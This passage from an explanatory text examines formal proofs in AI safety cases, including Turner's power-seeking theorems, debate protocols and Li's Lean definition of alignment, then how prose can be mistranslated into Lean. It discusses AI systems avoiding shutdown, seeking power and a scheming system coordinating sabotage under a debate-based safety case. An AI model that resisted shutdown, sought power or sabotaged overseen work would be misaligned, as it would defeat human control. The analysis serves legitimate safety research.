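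A probability inside a claim does not replace confidence in the claim. Suppose a developer argues that the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1%, and reviewers are 95% confident that the claim is right. In the remaining 5% of cases they know nothing about the risk, so the overall probability of catastrophe could be as high as

0.95 × 0.1% + 5% ≈ 5.1%.

Nearly all of this total comes from doubt about the argument, so lowering the figure in the claim from 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change it.

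Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons, such as deciding where more work would help most. In the five-premise argument, halving a 10% doubt about `revealing` raises the guarantee by five percentage points, while halving a 2% doubt about `same` raises it by one. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters partly in this way and partly by how much work each would take to resolve. A developer can quickly check whether it is about to release the version it tested, so it may still make sense to address `same` first.

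## Alignment arguments that are already theorems

The premises of an inability argument concern one AI system and its tests. Researchers have also proved theorems that bear on much broader claims, such as that most goals would lead an AI system to resist shutdown. A safety case could cite such a theorem without repeating its proof, but it would still need premises that connect the theorem's terms to real AI systems.

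| Claim about AI | What the theorem establishes | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Any rational agent must respect others | Given certain premises about agency, every agent has a right to freedom and well-being | Checked in Isabelle |
| AI systems tend to seek power | For most arrangements of rewards, keeping options open is optimal | Written by hand |
| People can oversee AI systems that debate each other | An honest debater has the advantage before a judge who checks a single step | Checked in Lean |
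| Rational AI systems can be aligned | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms amount to maximizing expected utility | Checked in Lean |

### Gewirth's argument that agents must respect others

In 1978 the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept a moral principle or contradict themselves. The principle requires agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. If Gewirth was right, the principle binds anything that reasons and acts for a purpose, human or not. In 2014 András Kornai, a mathematical linguist, proposed that it could therefore limit what an artificial general intelligence would do, and asked for a formal version that a machine could check. In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai and colleagues credit Fuenmayor and Benzmüller with producing one in Isabelle.

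The formalization needed a logic of obligation. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes an extended version of a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which obligations can depend on circumstances. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller embedded it in higher-order logic, as Benzmüller had done with modal logic, and added contexts so that "I" refers to whichever agent is reasoning. In words, their main premises are roughly these:

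1. Whatever an agent acts for is good from its point of view.
2. Whatever an agent needs for something good is also good from its point of view.
3. Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, and could have them or lack them.
4. If something is possible and necessarily good from an agent's point of view, it ought to be the case.
5. If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
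6. If someone interferes with something, it is not possible.
7. Whoever is an agent is essentially an agent.

The first three premises imply that each agent's freedom and well-being are good from its own point of view. Premise 7 makes this a necessary truth about the agent, so premise 4 implies that the agent ought to have them. Premises 5 and 6 then imply that nobody ought to interfere with the agent's freedom and well-being, which is how the formalization defines a right. The automated provers also exposed some minor problems in Gewirth's argument, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller fixed.

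Critics have long rejected the step in premise 4. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected in 1981 that needing something does not give anyone a right to it. If "ought" expresses only the agent's own interest, premise 4 is plausible, but the conclusion then gives nobody else a reason not to interfere. If "ought" is moral, a selfish agent can reject premise 4 without contradicting itself. The machine check confirms that the conclusion about rights follows from the premises, but this is weaker than Gewirth's claim that denying the principle is self-contradictory.

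Even an AI system that accepted every premise might not act on the conclusion. In Carmo and Jones's logic, something is obligatory only if it could fail to happen, so the theorem is compatible with agents that violate everyone's rights. Kornai's proposal therefore also needs the premises that the AI system is an agent in Gewirth's sense, accepts premise 4 in the moral sense, and does what it concludes it ought to do. Kornai and colleagues suggest keeping the system in a sandbox where its only outside tools are theorem provers, but they acknowledge that much of their proposal is still a research plan.

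### Why most rewards favor keeping options open

Many AI safety researchers expect AI systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each.

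In a simplified version of their main example, an agent can shut down, or it can enter a room and stay forever in corner A or corner B. It maximizes its long-run average reward. Suppose the rewards for these three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, in any of the six possible orders. Shutdown is best in the two orders that give it the 3, and entering the room is best in the other four.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping that reward with corner A's produces an arrangement in which entering the room is best. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favor the room as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues define "most" in this way, by taking any reward function and counting how many of all the rearrangements of its values among the states favor each choice.

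The general theorem covers any two sets of long-run outcomes, provided that the larger contains a relabeled copy of the smaller and that neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. For most rearrangements, ending up in the larger set is at least as good as ending up in the smaller. As a result, optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown whenever shutdown is a single state with no way out and there are other places to settle.

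Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can do on average across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A corner of the room has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Most rearrangements of the rewards usually favor the choice that leads to more power, but Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

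They only conjecture that farsighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents. To conclude that trained AI systems are likely to disempower humanity, one needs at least four more premises:

- The system acts optimally for some reward function, or in a sufficiently similar way.
- Training makes the rearrangements that favor keeping options open likely enough.
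- The model's list of states is a fair way to count outcomes.
- Keeping options open leads the system to take power from humanity as a whole.

Later work weakens the optimality premise. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the result to any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others that pursue different outcomes when their parameters change. This doesn't establish which policies training produces. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies tend to seek power for most reward settings insofar as they optimize the reward function they were trained on. Whether learned policies optimize that function is an empirical question.

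In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) attacks the premise about training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements of values that favor crime without making Thorstad any more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards. But they warn that designers may find it hard to avoid rewards that encourage harmful power-seeking.

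Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár answered the complaint more directly in 2023. They assumed that training leaves the agent with one of the goals consistent with its training rewards, and proved that under certain conditions the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their assumption narrows the set of goals, but calling shutdown avoidance likely still requires an assumption about which of the remaining goals training tends to produce.

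Thorstad thinks capable systems will rarely learn disastrous goals, partly because language models understand morality well. GPT-4o, for instance, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. This is evidence that the model knows the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. Thorstad concedes that systems with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

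A separate objection applies to the premise about counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has three states and the room still has two, Dreamland contains the best state in three fifths of the arrangements of five different rewards, compared with one third for shutdown in the original problem.

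Either most agents would now enter Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or they would treat its states as equivalent, in which case counting states is a poor guide to how agents behave. A defender can reply that training attaches value to features of the outside world, and that a running system can affect many more of these than one counting sheep in Dreamland. That is a plausible assumption about training, but it is not part of the theorem.

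The step to human disempowerment is the largest. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of our goals, yet few of us rob banks, because we also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people might fail to stop a system that already wanted to disempower them, so it doesn't show that a system would want power that much.

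The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined a related question by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Gallow found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping present desires and toward having more choices later, but none toward acquiring resources. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Turner's thesis argues the opposite, that a real-world agent can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. Both views can be true, depending on the kind of power and which outcomes matter to the agent. The theorems apply only after someone has specified these.

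### Debate and the judge who checks one step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a person who couldn't check a long piece of work could still decide which debater was right about a small part of it. Their theoretical analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved a result in which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with no such limit.

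Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to exclude studies with clear flaws, which calls for human judgment. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. Debater A carries out the instructions one step at a time. For each question of judgment, it states how likely a person would be to answer "yes".
2. Debater B can stop A at any step and claim a mistake.
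3. Suppose A gave a probability of 3/4 that people would see a clear flaw in some study, and B objects. Human raters then answer that question and no other.
4. If close to 3/4 of them see a flaw, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

The theorem covers questions that the full procedure would answer correctly with probability above 2/3 if a person made every judgment call in it. If the answer is "yes", an honest A convinces the judge with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. If the answer is "no" and B is honest, A convinces the judge with probability at most 2/5, whatever A does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these probabilities.

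The theorem also requires the procedure to be stable. Small errors in the probabilities could otherwise accumulate over thousands of steps, even if each was too small to detect. Let O and O′ be two ways that people might answer the questions of judgment. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if, for every input,

|P(result is "yes" with O) − P(result is "yes" with O′)| < K × d(O, O′),

where d(O, O′) is the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any single question. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Every procedure satisfies the condition for some K roughly proportional to its length, but the debate saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the length.

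That number can be huge even when it doesn't depend on the task's length. In the protocol as written, the raters answer the disputed question 192d² log 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, this comes to about 20 million answers, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in A's probability. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, and a practical protocol might need far fewer answers.

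Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized this theorem in Lean 4 and published the code, which they wrote mainly to learn Lean. The Lean version differs from the written protocol in a few details: it takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of having the debaters generate them together, and it uses different constants. Where the constants conflict, they tell readers to trust the formalized ones. The code also gives each participant separate access to human judgment, so that it can count each one's questions.

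The theorem defines a correct answer as whatever people would conclude by carefully following the full procedure. If people are systematically wrong about which studies have flaws, the honest debater wins by predicting their mistakes. The proof also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and it covers only work that a person could have checked by reading all of it.

The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues shows how much a developer would have to add. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an AI system does AI research inside an isolated data center and might sabotage it. Debate training is supposed to make the system honest enough for this use. The sketch requires support of several kinds:

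| Claim | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Efficient debaters could reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its strategy | Proof |
| At equilibrium, debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure | Proof |
| Training has stopped producing much improvement | Observation |
| The debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward | Tests that nobody yet knows how to design |
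| Human judges make only small systematic errors | Trial debates |
| Simulated judges match the human ones | Capability evaluations |
| Small changes in probabilities rarely make the full procedure's answers false | None yet |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training and checks that it works |
| The system cannot do serious damage with so few errors | Threat modeling and a calculation |

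The Lean theorem does not directly provide either proof in the table. The sketch uses a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one system splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Researchers designed it to handle obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies protocols with a single AI prover instead of two debaters, still mentions obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate.

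The row with no support corresponds closely to the Lipschitz condition. The theorem about the older protocol assumes stability, so someone has to show that real research questions are stable. Buhl and colleagues point out that their protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, so instability would make the system less useful but not necessarily unsafe.

The claim that a small number of errors is harmless also needs care. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions with an average error rate of 1%, and sabotage requires 100 bad actions. The expected number of errors is 10, so the probability of 100 or more is at most 10/100, or 10%. That probability would be negligible if the errors were independent, but a scheming system might coordinate them. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a deployment in which sabotage needs many bad actions and the system cannot coordinate between sessions.

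A proof assistant could help with the steps between the claims in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues label some of these steps deductive even though the subclaims don't strictly imply the claim, because an author could rephrase them so that they do. Lean would require that rephrasing. It would not catch a problem they raise about debate itself, which is that a debater might define a term differently in separate subclaims while each judge sees only one of them.

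### The utility theorem and a definition of alignment

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers any system that chooses by expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented by expected utility. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proves their theorem in Lean 4 for finite sets of outcomes and presents it as a foundation for AI alignment.

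The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. It has three main axioms:

- **Order:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than r and q lies between them, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

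The proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, Rome has a utility of 0.7. The agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of scale and zero point. Lean checked the theorem but not the prose around it, where one of Li's examples multiplies Rome's utility by 4, adds 1 and gets 3.5 instead of 3.8.

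The theorem does not restrict what the agent wants, so an AI system that prefers human extinction to everything else can satisfy all the axioms. If anything, the theorem supports the power-seeking argument, because it gives a reason to treat AI systems as maximizers of expected utility. But that reason applies only to systems that satisfy the axioms, and people often violate the independence axiom in experiments.

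Li's connection to alignment depends on a separate definition of what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences. Besides the axioms, it has two conditions, given here in simplified notation, where `pref p q` means that the AI system considers p at least as good as q:

```
deferencePrinciple:
  ∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q

safetyConstraint:
  ∀ p x, isCatastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
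```

According to Li's explanation of the deference principle, the AI system should prefer p to q if humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r. The formula swaps p and q in this condition, so it requires the AI system to rank p at least as high as q when q does at least as well as p by human standards.

The safety constraint is supposed to make the AI system avoid any lottery p with a chance of catastrophe, by requiring that some lottery q be preferable to p. But `pref` includes ties, and every lottery is at least as good as itself. Choosing q = p therefore always satisfies the requirement, so the constraint rules nothing out.

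A countermodel shows the combined effect. Suppose the only outcomes are flourishing and extinction, and humans prefer whichever lottery makes flourishing more likely. An AI system that assigns utility 1 to extinction and 0 to flourishing meets both conditions, so its preferences count as aligned under the definition, while a system with those utilities swapped violates the deference principle. Lean accepts the definition because the formulas are well formed.

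Swapping p and q in the condition of the deference principle would exclude the first of these AI systems and admit the second. It would also admit a system that is indifferent between all outcomes. Requiring q to be strictly better than p would exclude the indifferent system, but the safety constraint would still be too weak. Suppose an AI system assigns utility 1 to paradise, 0.9 to catastrophe and 0 to a minor inconvenience. Paradise is strictly better than any lottery with a chance of catastrophe, so the system satisfies the stricter constraint, yet it would choose certain catastrophe over the inconvenience. Even with a good definition, a developer would still have to show that a trained system satisfies it, and the utility theorem does not help with that.

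Li's section on learning rewards from human feedback has a more serious fault. It assumes as an axiom, without proof, that a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a suitable dataset. As printed, this axiom leads to a contradiction:

1. Take two different lotteries, a and b, and a dataset with one entry, "a is preferred to b". The dataset passes both of Li's tests, since it is not empty and does not also contain the reverse.
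2. Take a reward model that ranks a above b and makes no other comparison. Lean permits this because Li's definition includes the expected-utility formula only as a default, which a user can override.
3. The model fits the dataset, so by the axiom its preferences are complete. It must therefore rank b at least as high as b itself.
4. By step 2, it makes no such comparison.

The utility theorem comes earlier in the paper and does not need the reward-learning axiom. But anyone who assumed that axiom in a safety case could use it to prove that any AI system is safe.

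## What is lost or added when prose becomes formal

Lean accepted Li's definition of alignment even though an AI system that prefers extinction satisfies it, so people have to judge whether a formal text matches what its author meant. Logicians call a formula an adequate formalization of a sentence if it can replace the sentence when someone assesses an argument, but they disagree about how to tell whether a formula is adequate.

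### What makes a formalization adequate

By a common test, a formula is correct if every formally valid argument that contains it is also valid in prose. For example, ∀x Passed(x) is the wrong formula for "some of the models passed" because it implies that model A passed, and the sentence doesn't.

In *Adequate formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2008) find two problems with this test. First, a formula has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can finish checking them. Second, to check even one, we have to know which sentence the other formula in the argument expresses, which requires applying the same test to that formula. This circularity also threatens the purpose of formalizing, because we have to decide which arguments are valid in order to judge the formula, when we wanted to use the formula to decide which arguments are valid.

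Baumgartner and Lampert compare truth conditions instead. Under every interpretation that logic allows, the formula has to be true exactly when the sentence would be. If several equivalent formulas qualify, they prefer the one closest to the sentence's wording. Take the argument "Cameron is a mother; therefore, Cameron is a woman", with M for "is a mother", W for "is a woman" and C for "has a child":

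```
M(c)          therefore  W(c)     invalid
M(c) ∧ W(c)   therefore  W(c)     valid, but the premise repeats the conclusion
W(c) ∧ C(c)   therefore  W(c)     valid
```

Only the last version meets their criterion. The other two treat M and W as independent, so logic allows an interpretation in which Cameron is a mother but not a woman, which the prose rules out. They concede that ordinary language often doesn't show how to break statements into independent parts.

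Their criterion still depends on people's judgments about the prose, so a formula that conflicts with those judgments is wrong. They accept the surprising consequence that logic can display the structure of an argument but can never show that an argument people consider valid is a fallacy.

Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, argue that treating formalization as an analysis of meaning causes more problems than it solves. They look instead at a sentence's role in arguments. They say its formula should be reliable, making only correct arguments valid, and ambitious, making as many of them valid as possible. For example, M(c) is a reliable but not very ambitious formula for "Cameron is a mother".

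Reinmuth, in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, objects that applying such criteria to one formula at a time makes equivalence trivial. An author could use the same formula for two claims whose equivalence takes work to prove, and the proof would shrink to "p, therefore p".

Georg Brun, in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument*, combines truth conditions and closeness to the wording with a requirement to translate similar sentences in similar ways. His example is "every head of a horse is a head of an animal", which follows from "every horse is an animal". Two candidate formulas are:

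```
A:  ∀x(∃y(Horse(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)) → ∃y(Animal(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)))
B:  ∀x(Horse(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y,x)  → Animal(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y,x))
```

The formulas differ only in situations where some horses are not animals, and nobody can say what the sentence would mean there, so truth conditions don't settle the choice between them. Brun rejects formula B because it turns "head of a horse" into "horse with a head". Translated the same way, the false sentence "every head of a horse is a horse" becomes "every horse with a head is a horse", which is a logical truth.

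Brun's method also makes the circularity less severe, because he allows that some judgments are firmer than others. We can test a translation method on sentences nobody disputes and then apply it to the argument in doubt. *Reconstructing Arguments* treats this as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust formulas and judgments until they fit together. Computational hermeneutics, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used on Lowe's argument, automates part of this process.

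A countermodel needs particular care, because every valid argument also has an invalid formalization. Brun gives this example:

1. If all tigers are stripy, there are no tigers that are not stripy.
2. There are no tigers that are not stripy.
3. Therefore, all tigers are stripy.

This argument becomes the fallacy "if p then q; q; therefore p" when each sentence is formalized as a single letter, but it is valid when formalized with predicates for "tiger" and "stripy". Brun argues in *Logical Forms* that one adequate valid formalization is enough to show that an argument is valid, since adequate formalizations of the same argument differ only in how much detail they capture.

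A reviewer can recognize a misleading countermodel by describing it in words. If the description is "No tiger lacks stripes, but not all tigers are stripy", the countermodel is misleading because the sentence contradicts itself. "The AI system can carry out the attack but failed the test" describes a possible situation, and the people who wrote the safety case can see that their argument doesn't exclude it without trusting any formula.

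### What a translation can lose

| What goes missing | Prose | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | A model that fails the test very likely lacks the skill | Every model that fails the test lacks the skill |
| The context | The pump is safe for hospital use | `Safe pump` |
| Exceptions | Operators normally answer an alarm within a minute | Operators answer every alarm within a minute |
| An ambiguity of scope | An expert reviewed every test | One expert reviewed them all, *or* each test had some expert |

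A hedge can express the author's doubt about a claim, or it can be part of the claim. In the first case, the doubt can stay outside the formula, as a probability that reviewers attach to the premise. In the second, the author might mean that 1% of the models that fail a test for a skill have the skill anyway. One such model is then 99% likely to lack the skill, but the chance that a hundred of them all lack it is only about 37%, if the cases are independent. Formalizing the premise as a statement about every model therefore makes it much weaker support for a claim about one model.

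Formalizing "alarms are normally answered on time" as "alarms are answered on time" can make the premises contradictory. If the logs contain a single late answer and the author adds it as a fact, any conclusion can be proved from the premises. The author could add "unless the alarm is exceptional" to the premise, but would then have to show that the alarm in question is not exceptional.

`Safe pump` doesn't specify a setting, so someone could wrongly cite a claim about hospital use in an argument about home use. Adding the setting to the predicate, as in `Safe pump hospital`, prevents this.

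"An expert reviewed every test" can mean that one expert reviewed all the tests, or that each test was reviewed by some expert, possibly a different one each time. A formula makes the scope clear, but it doesn't show that the translator had to choose between these readings. If the safety case depends on someone having noticed inconsistencies between tests, it needs the first reading.

### What a translation can add

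Baumgartner and Lampert call it unscrupulous to write "mother" as M(c) ∧ W(c), because this builds in the conclusion. A definition can do the same, for example if a developer defines "safe" as "handles every hazard".

Formalizing the word "if" often gives it a meaning that authors don't intend. In standard logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. So as long as nobody steals the weights, the formula for "if thieves stole the weights, they could not remove the safeguards" is true no matter how easily thieves could remove the safeguards. The prose is about what would happen after a theft. Expressing this requires something like the modal logic used for Gödel's argument, with accessible worlds in which a theft occurs.

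Proof assistants can also supply values that the prose leaves undefined. In Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, dividing by zero gives zero. This makes an untested system look reliable:

```
def failureRate (failures tests : ℕ) : ℚ := failures / tests

theorem untested : failureRate 0 0 ≤ 1/100 := by
  norm_num [failureRate]
```

The definition is reasonable for any system that someone has tested, but it lets Lean prove that an untested system has a failure rate of at most 1%. Adding the premise that at least one test was run fixes this.

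In Isabelle/HOL, every type has at least one member. If an author introduces a type for outside reviewers and adds the premise that all of them approved the system, Isabelle can prove that some outside reviewer approved it, even if the developer never hired one. Lean allows empty types, so the same inference fails there.

The choice of type can also make a theorem vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translator that received the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator produced:

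```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption `h` is impossible and the theorem is provable. If x were a real number, about 1.46 would satisfy `h` and the theorem would be false. Lean's list of axioms doesn't reveal this fault because it doesn't include a theorem's own assumptions, such as `h`.

### Proving a different statement

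According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version for even numbers n from 6 upward:

```
intended:   there are odd primes p and q with  p + q = n
submitted:  there are odd primes p and q with  (p + q) - n = 0
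```

The two lines are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. This means the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the submitted version for every n. The proof used real primes, standard arithmetic and no extra axioms, and it passed all six kernel checks of the online tool Comparator Live. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, 6 was the only one that equalled their sum.

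The kernels made no mistake, since the submitted statement is true. According to the documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Comparator guarantees that a proof establishes the same statement as a separate "challenge" file, but someone still has to read that file. A Lean user would probably notice the subtraction in one line but might miss it in a long development.

A mismatch between prose and formal code does not have to be deceptive. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean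 code could easily have assumed that it did.

The dispute about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerns the steps in the middle. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations for fluid flow can "blow up", which settles a famous prize problem. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that it doesn't verify the proof in OpenAI's paper. They compared two estimates. One is a bound on a function N⁻¹F, which solves a differential equation involving F:

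```
paper:  ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ  ≤  C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ  ≤  K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value taken by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative. The other estimate bounds the effect of pressure. Its Lean version includes a term for how sharply the velocity changes, which the paper's version lacks, and is proved differently.

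Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof is no evidence for the paper's estimates, though they do not claim the estimates are false. In a simpler example, they gave an AI model a true theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1, with a proof that incorrectly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of that proof. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, so the check did not reveal the error in the prose proof.

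Whether it matters that the formal proof differs from the prose one depends on what people want from the check. If they want to know whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is true, a different proof is just as good, because mathematicians accept the axioms that both proofs use. In a safety case, however, a different proof may use different premises, and the tests and reports collected to support the prose premises may not support those in the Lean file.

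### Can any program resolve every ambiguity?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on automatic translation. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For one polynomial p, the author lets n be the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

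The number r may not exist, so the remark is less trivial than it looks. For example, if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives r the value 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to refuse such a text. They prove that with nine or more unknowns, no program can determine for every polynomial in the list whether n exists, even with the help of a hypothetical device that could tell whether any given program ever stops. They use definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to construct problems at every level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty, so a translator that always answered correctly would have to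 solve problems beyond any fixed level.

The theorem rules out one procedure that gives the right answer for every possible text. It does not imply that any particular text is impossible to translate, and a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" or asks the author escapes it. A translator can also make the existence of n an explicit assumption:

```
theorem remark (h : ∃ n, NoSolution n) : …
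```

Bastounis and colleagues might not count adding `h` as a premise as faithful, since the textbook's remark has no condition. For an audit it is arguably better, because readers can see the hidden assumption and anyone who wants to rely on the remark has to prove `h`.

A short safety argument rarely contains definitions like these. "The first test that the system failed" refers to something if the test log contains a failure, which anyone can check. The ambiguities that cause trouble in safety cases are ones that computation cannot resolve, such as whether "safe" includes financial harm when the author never decided.

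### Tests of faithfulness

The most direct test is to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Xena lists this first among four questions to ask about Lean code, ahead of whether the code compiles. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is at least 3. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false: a = b = c = 0 is a solution when n = 3.

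A one-line statement is quick to read, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. A startup called Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and readers would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool called Lean Compass that picks out those lines. The tool follows the definitions used in a theorem's statement, then the definitions used in those definitions, and ignores whatever appears only in proofs. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced 227 items to 14. The average reduction was at least 94% in three projects consisting mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project with many layers of definitions.

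Lean Compass would remove nothing from the inability argument formalized earlier, because that file is almost all axioms, which Lean Compass always keeps. A short safety argument is quick to read anyway. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) suggests a game for practising how to spot errors in formal statements. A language model writes one correct Lean statement and one with a subtle error, and players try to find the error.

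Other tests find some faults without anyone having to spot them:

| Test | Fermat with 0 included | Goldbach with Lean's subtraction | 3ˣ = 5 with x a natural number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to prove the statement | Finds the fault, since no proof exists | Misses it | Misses it |
| Find a case that meets the assumptions | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Check examples and expected consequences | Finds it at a = b = c = 0 | Finds it at n = 20 | Finds it, since 45 also follows |
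| Translate back into prose | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | May find it |

Proving a statement shows that it is not too strong, because a false statement has no proof. According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If a definition had accidentally left out one of the groups, the statement would have been false. But a proof is poor evidence that a statement is strong enough. A definition that accidentally let in every simple group would have made the statement easier to prove.

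Translating the formal statement back into prose works best if the translator has not seen the original. It can reveal that "odd" has become "prime", but it may hide a subtler change. A translator who reads Lean's function for the smallest member of a set will naturally write "the smallest n", which restores the original wording and hides the default value. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the back-translation can be unfaithful, so people have to check it too.

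Two teams can also formalize the same text independently and compare the results. For the Navier–Stokes problem, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* provides a separately written statement of the four alternatives that would settle it. Proving two complete statements equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, since any two provable statements imply each other. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are equivalent in this sense. Comparing the statements part by part reveals more. For example, the conditions p + q = n and (p + q) − n = 0 disagree at p = q = 3 and n = 20 in Lean's natural numbers, where 6 − 20 is 0.

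If a formal model of software is executable, engineers can run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a low-effort way to catch translation errors, though it doesn't prove that the two always agree.

### When there is no accepted definition

Mathematicians can compare a Lean definition of "prime" with one they all accept, but "safe" has no such agreed definition, which weakens several of the tests of whether a formalization is faithful. A proof that a system is safe is no evidence that the formal text captures what "safe" means, since the authors chose premises that would make the proof work. Translating the formal text back into English doesn't help if `Safe` is an uninterpreted predicate, because the translation just repeats the word "safe".

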